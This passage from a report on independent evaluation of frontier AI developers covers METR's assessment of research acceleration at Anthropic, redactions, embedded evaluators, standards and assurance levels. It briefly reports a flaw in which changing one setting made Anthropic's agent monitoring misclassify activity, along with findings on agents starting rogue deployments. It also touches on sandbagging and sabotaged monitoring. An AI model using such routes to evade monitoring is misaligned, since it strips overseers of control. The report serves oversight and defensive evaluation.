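| Interviews | About 15 with key staff, on a wide range of topics agreed in advance |

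The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few other items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data. Their help probably made the work possible in eleven weeks, but it left METR relying on Anthropic's employees to find much of the evidence.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

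acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year after that date as it had in two years before it. For example, a score that rose by 10 points a year before that date would rise by 19 points a year after it (invented figures).

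The estimate depends on which models METR counts. The Indian Express reports that the data included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that only insiders could test. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

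In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which could make the acceleration look larger than it is, and Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen again recently.

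METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and the causes simply add up, AI added 80% of the old rate and everything else added 20%, so without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is very unsure of the 80% figure and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the review had lasted only one week, METR might have reported one of its earlier views.

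### Why the staff polls were weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from a company's rate of progress.

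Simple arithmetic shows how far apart those two can be. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI makes staff 12 times faster (k = 12) at tasks that used to take 55% of development time (s = 55%), the company's progress only about doubles, because staff still have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to make a decision. Staff could therefore be right about how much faster they do those tasks even if overall progress is much slower, though their estimate of a 12-fold speedup could also be wrong.

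Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. For example, if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

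### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that details of what was speeding up its AI development were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

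The reason is plausible, since a description of an efficient training method could help a competitor. But the public can't see the evidence, so it can't judge whether Anthropic removed more than necessary. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

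Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Under that standard, outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets companies learn from one another and makes it easier to tell a tough, competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. METR says its Anthropic report did not achieve this level of transparency.

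Some of the conclusions depend more on hidden evidence than others. The public version includes the calculation from the benchmark index, so readers can at least see how METR reached 1.9. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts, and METR was unsure of its conclusion about bottlenecks, so a regulator should give that conclusion much less weight.

A regulator may also be able to see more than the public. If the European Commission needed the full evidence to judge whether Anthropic complied with the AI Act, it could use its power to demand documents. This would keep the details from competitors and let someone other than METR dispute METR's interpretation.

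### Anthropic's own threshold

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

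METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

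Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted the consequences of meeting the threshold without agreeing that its current models had met it.

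### A survey that could not support its conclusion

An evaluator can agree with a developer's conclusion and still reject the evidence for it, as an earlier review shows. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

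METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, every one of them could have chosen it.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
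- Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but not the employees whose answers implied a low risk, so it was more likely to correct mistakes in one direction than in the other.
- Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR found the last fault only because Anthropic described the follow-up conversations in private correspondence. Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence, so METR published one review of the original report and another that accounted for the expected correction, which let readers see what the outside check had changed.

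METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had credibly reported such automation after months of public use. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators have no evidence from public use for an unreleased model, so the developer's own records have to be much better.

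METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its training methods. Anthropic included several of these measures in the material it supplied for the later assessment.

### How much a redaction statement can carry

When a developer can edit a report, the evaluator can add a redaction statement saying whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions. This lets readers know that evidence is missing without revealing the secret. METR has worked under several sets of rules:

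| Work | The developer's control over publication | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Could redact, and could veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Exercise with four developers, February to March 2026 | Approved the release of its non-public information, and could withdraw silently before doing so | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing, except where the report said so |
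| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four, which the companies saw a week before publication but could not veto. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

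The companies are unlikely to have welcomed that finding, so its publication is some evidence that the process doesn't suppress bad news. But METR describes weaknesses that readers could not have guessed from the redaction statement. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it rarely challenged them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

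The right to withdraw silently is a bigger problem. Suppose ten companies joined such an exercise and the two with serious problems withdrew. The public report would cover eight companies with no serious problems, and its redaction statement would still be accurate. Readers know that four companies completed METR's exercise, but they can't tell whether a fifth started it.

A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. If a developer withholds a test result, the evaluator may honestly report that nothing important is missing. METR reviewed the unredacted version of the sabotage report and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). That access lets an evaluator see what the developer removed before publication, but not what it left out of both versions.

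A regulator can rely on a redaction statement mainly when the evaluator reports that important evidence is missing, as METR did in November, because the evaluator has little reason to make that up. An evaluator that reports nothing important is missing should also list what it requested, what it received and what the developer refused.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI proposed a more permanent arrangement, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators would work at the developer's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, much as government inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. The developer could let them see more because the material would stay on its own equipment.

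METR had already tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks looking for ways past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. They found that changing a single setting could cause the company to misclassify an agent's activity, making the activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer was more limited. METR and Redwood Research could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

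GovAI's paper sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make:

| Choice | Main options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, models' behaviour | All three, as a minimum |
| Information | Computer systems, staff, documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
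| Timing | When the developer agrees, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a full report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee first, then the board, and eventually government for the most serious unresolved problems |

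The first row concerns how a company controls its own AI. A regulator who wanted to check the intrusion claim with an embedded assessment would have to add the developer's internal capability tests to it.

Developers may hesitate to let evaluators into their offices, where they could overhear secrets unrelated to their work. GovAI suggests vetting evaluators, giving them company laptops, and making them wait before they take a job with a competitor, as some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Courts could also order developers to hand over what evaluators write, as a federal court did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

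To reduce that risk, the paper suggests that a developer might be allowed to withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would bring back the problem of silent withdrawal, so a regulator that accepts such a clause should at least require public notice that the assessment ended early.

Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026, separately from the assessment METR was then finishing. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot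 veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, which currently includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. When a company says it has an "independent evaluator", a regulator should therefore ask what rights the evaluator has.

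### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees may tell an evaluator working on site things they would not put in a formal document, including worries they have never raised with managers. They are less likely to do so if a colleague escorts the evaluator everywhere, as developers may want for security.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with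 METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A developer needs rules on confidential information, and an employee could break them while talking to an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because people who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may say as little as possible.

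Suppose ten engineers know that their company has hidden a test result, and each has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that the evaluator finds out falls to about 40%. Both figures assume that the engineers decide independently, and the chance would be lower if they all followed the same cautious manager.

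Clear rules for talking to evaluators would help both the company and its staff. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A written access agreement could go further by listing what employees may tell the evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within the list. The evaluator should ask every interviewee whether anyone has told them to avoid a subject, and report how many said yes.

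## Judging the evaluator and the report

The evaluator reports its findings to the regulator, which has not repeated the tests and may never see the questions. The regulator therefore has to judge the findings by how the evaluator worked, how much the evaluator could check, and who could influence the result. It also needs to know what the developer did about any problem the evaluator found.

### What the technical standards cover

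A management standard describes how a company should organise its work, while a measurement standard describes how to run or report a test. ISO/IEC 27001, a management standard for information security, requires certified companies to maintain their security controls and correct weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to AI. A developer could hold both certificates and still have a model that completes the intrusion exercise, because certifying a company's procedures doesn't involve measuring what its models can do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build and use a system and the results it produces.

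Measurement standards for AI are newer and less complete. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR, SecureBio, AVERI and other independent evaluators formed this network in December 2025. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft covering tests that a computer can run and score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out how developers should report tests of chemical and biological abilities. The AI Standards Hub summarises an ISO/IEC technical specification on the quality of AI systems.

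| Standard | Issuer and status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum; voluntary | Evaluators choose their own methods and criteria for success, receive the same pay whatever they find, and disclose who they are, what they tested, their conflicts of interest and any limits on access or publication |
| AI 800-2 | CAISI, part of NIST; voluntary draft, January 2026 | A defined objective, suitable benchmarks, and good practice in running the tests, analysing them and reporting the results |
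| STREAM | A group of researchers; voluntary, August 2025 | Enough detail about each test for outsiders to interpret the result |
| Specification on AI quality | ISO/IEC; guidance | An evaluation of each relevant aspect of quality, with no set metrics or thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | European Union; voluntary | Qualified independent evaluators with adequate access and time |

An evaluator could follow AEF-1 perfectly and still run a poor test, because the standard covers working conditions and disclosure rather than the test itself. AI 800-2 does cover the test, but only for automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on AI 800-2 in its July guidance for outside evaluators.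 That guidance leaves out agent tests, open-ended probing by experts and the interpretation of results, and the intrusion claim depends mostly on these. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers CAISI related findings by Princeton researchers on how reliably AI agents perform.

CAISI has also published a statistical method, in a document called AI 800-3. It treats a model's chance p of answering a question correctly as depending on both the model and the question. In its simplest form, this can be written as

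log(p / (1 − p)) = a + e,

where a is the model's ability and e is how easy the question is. A model with an a of 1 would answer a question of average difficulty (e = 0) correctly 73% of the time, and a harder one (e = −1) 50% of the time. Separating the two helps a regulator compare evaluators who used different questions. CAISI tried methods of this kind on results from 22 leading models and found that they often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques.

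Under STREAM, a developer's report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and none for the rest. The criteria were tested on existing reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find difficult to follow. A regulator should look at the separate grades as well as the total, because a report that satisfies half the criteria and ignores the rest scores the same as one that partly satisfies them all. A single omission, such as the token budget, can make a clean result impossible to interpret even if the report includes everything else.

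International standards may stay general for some time. NIST has outlined a standard on AI testing that it wants to submit to ISO/IEC, but the outline avoids prescribing methods because they change quickly. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office was still gathering views in mid-2026 on how independent and qualified an outside evaluator must be under the Code of Practice.

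None of these documents sets a pass mark for a dangerous ability, a minimum effort for drawing it out, or a method for detecting sandbagging, so the regulator has to settle these points when it agrees on the claim with the developer. The developers' own rules often don't help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides. When a framework is this vague, an auditor can only confirm that the company followed it.

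### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The AALs are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. Each AAL includes the access of the one below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | At least several months | Several years | Continuous |
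| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; staff from several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, decision or employee | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests, some expert probing, document review | Rerunning some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automatic monitoring of models and computing; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware attestation, several separate audit teams, attempts to defeat the monitoring itself |
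| What it can expose | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| What it can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Undisclosed models; long-running concealment | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring, tampered hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |
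| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Many of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, so they stand to benefit if demand for audits grows. The levels are still useful to a sceptical regulator because they show what auditors take on trust at each level.

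The intrusion claim needs at least an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 audit could refute the claim, but a clean result would give it little support because AAL-1 can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation.

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable. First, an auditor at these levels has to be confident that nothing important is missing, but even a small action can have large consequences, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Second, the auditor has to keep watching, because such changes can happen almost instantly. Third, the records that would reassure an outsider are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Proofs of training could help with all three problems once they work for the largest models.

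In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. Anthropic gave METR employees access to internal systems in October. This is a step towards AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, and METR's access excludes the design of the models.

### Grading METR's assessment of Anthropic

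METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic had several features of an AAL-2 audit. It lasted eleven weeks and included computing records and staff interviews. But METR worked largely from data that Anthropic's staff supplied and helped to analyse, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered directly and reruns some of the company's tests. METR also investigated one subject, the speed of AI research, while an AAL-2 audit covers a company's safety practices more broadly.

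The assessment therefore belongs at the upper end of AAL-1, though someone who counts a company's internal records as direct evidence could reasonably argue for AAL-2. The lower grade means that anyone who relies on METR's estimate has to assume that Anthropic's figures were accurate and complete. It is not a criticism of METR's competence.

Many evaluations would get no grade. For example, SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model, but even AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks.

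### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Philanthropists and developers pay for most AI evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to report bad news, and so may an unpaid evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model. AEF-1 requires that the evaluator's pay does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because the evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

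Financial auditing shows how this can go wrong. Companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Conflicts of interest have persisted, and auditors still sometimes focus on procedure and miss wider problems. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, which auditors don't claim.

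Some safeguards from finance seem to help. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings personally, and other work suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may raise its quality. Financial rules also treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to apply in AI, because few evaluators have six developers as clients, and even six equal clients would each provide almost 17% of an evaluator's income.

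Developers usually choose the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate", and leaves developers to decide when that is. A developer can therefore pick the evaluator least likely to find a problem. The regulator should ask whether the developer approached any other evaluator first and, if so, why that evaluator did not do the work.

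A company that controls publication can undo the other safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases its regulator, should receive the full report, while the public gets a summary the auditor has confirmed to be fair. A redaction statement helps only if the evaluator is free to write it. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the evaluator should keep a record of every change the company requests.

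### A small field

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle to growth than staffing. A yearly AAL-2 audit of each of the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 would cost about $12 million at the lowest estimate, less than a fifth of the UK institute's budget. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half staff for eleven weeks. To use invented figures, if each of the 12 companies had four major releases a year, and each release needed four reviews of that size on different risks, the work would occupy about 115 people full-time. That would be a large share of the present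 field, and many people in it spend their time on research.

Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators have far less money than developers and might turn down the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. They propose a legal "safe harbour" that would protect evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. If lawmakers draft it too broadly, neither the developer nor the evaluator will be liable when an audited model causes harm.

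### Pooled funds, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

A pooled fund would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any single client. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that leading developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. The proposal describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, and companies could stop paying if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy, with the regulator assigning evaluators, would avoid both problems.

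Insurers could also pay for evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would allow a market for insuring the risks of advanced AI, since insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks today. But insurers need good evaluations before they can sell much cover, so they are unlikely to fund the first ones. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying, because there is little evidence on how well each one works.

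Accreditation would test whether evaluators are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. University researchers could train for it and do some of the work part-time. But existing evaluators would probably write the requirements, and could make them hard for newcomers to meet. A qualification also can't show whether a particular test was any good.

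An oversight body could check that by inspecting finished audits. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit organisation modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The oversight body could give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Even before such a body exists, a regulator could ask a second evaluator to repeat ten of the 59 intrusion attempts and read the records of the rest, which might reveal that a broken tool caused all the failures.

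Box-ticking is a serious problem for all of these schemes. If a standard requires 59 attempts at an exercise, an evaluator can comply by making 59 hopeless attempts with poor software. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change, but looser rules make it easier for a developer to find an evaluator who interprets them generously. Inspecting the work is a better defence than writing longer rules, since an inspector can see whether the attempts were serious.

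Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. The people best qualified to inspect AI audits have mostly worked for developers or evaluators, and may want to do so again. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods between jobs, significant board representation from outside both industries, and a role for several governments in appointing board members. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but exclude some of the few experts available. Where the law allows, the most practical protection is for the regulator to choose the evaluator, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

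### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate report does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations. It covers 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026.

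| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings that influenced policy | 40 of 211 |
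| Cases in which that influence involved binding action | 1 |

A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific step, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This strict test would miss a fix that a company made quietly to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning about the problem. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety issues that developers corrected before release.

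Companies may therefore have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 cases, they would have responded to 57% of the significant risks. The study's most useful result for a regulator is that nobody outside the companies knows the true share. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. For example, a regulator could give the developer 30 days to answer each finding in writing and have the evaluator check any repair.

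### What the report has to contain

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. At a discussion summarised by UK AISI, participants thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be, given how much evaluations vary. A regulator can let the format vary and still require certain facts.

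The report should explain how the evaluator set the model up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. For an agent, the report should also list the tools it could use and its token budget.

The report needs an expiry date as well as a list of the changes that require a new test. The developer can report changes to its own model, but nobody has a duty to report a fall in token prices or the release of better hacking software. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the evaluator should record the refusal and, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, draw an unfavourable conclusion from it.

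| What the report must state | Example for the intrusion claim |
|---|---|
| The claim and pass mark, and when the two sides agreed them | Success in fewer than 5% of attempts, agreed before the first run |
| The exact system tested | Hashes of the weights and settings; helpful-only version with filters off |
| Access and time, including refused requests | 20 business days; fine-tuning allowed, activations refused |
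| How hard the evaluator tried | 59 attempts at 100 million tokens each, the tools used, and a repeat after fine-tuning |
| Every result, including runs that ended early, with its uncertainty | No successes in 59 attempts, so a success rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence |
| The assurance level, and what the evaluator could not rule out | AAL-1; the developer may have a stronger model it did not disclose |
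| Who paid, who chose the evaluator and who could edit the report | A levy paid, the regulator chose, and the developer could redact trade secrets |
| The developer's objections and its response to each problem | It called the network unrealistic; it has fixed one of two faults |
| When the finding expires | After six months, or sooner if the developer makes a change that requires a new test |
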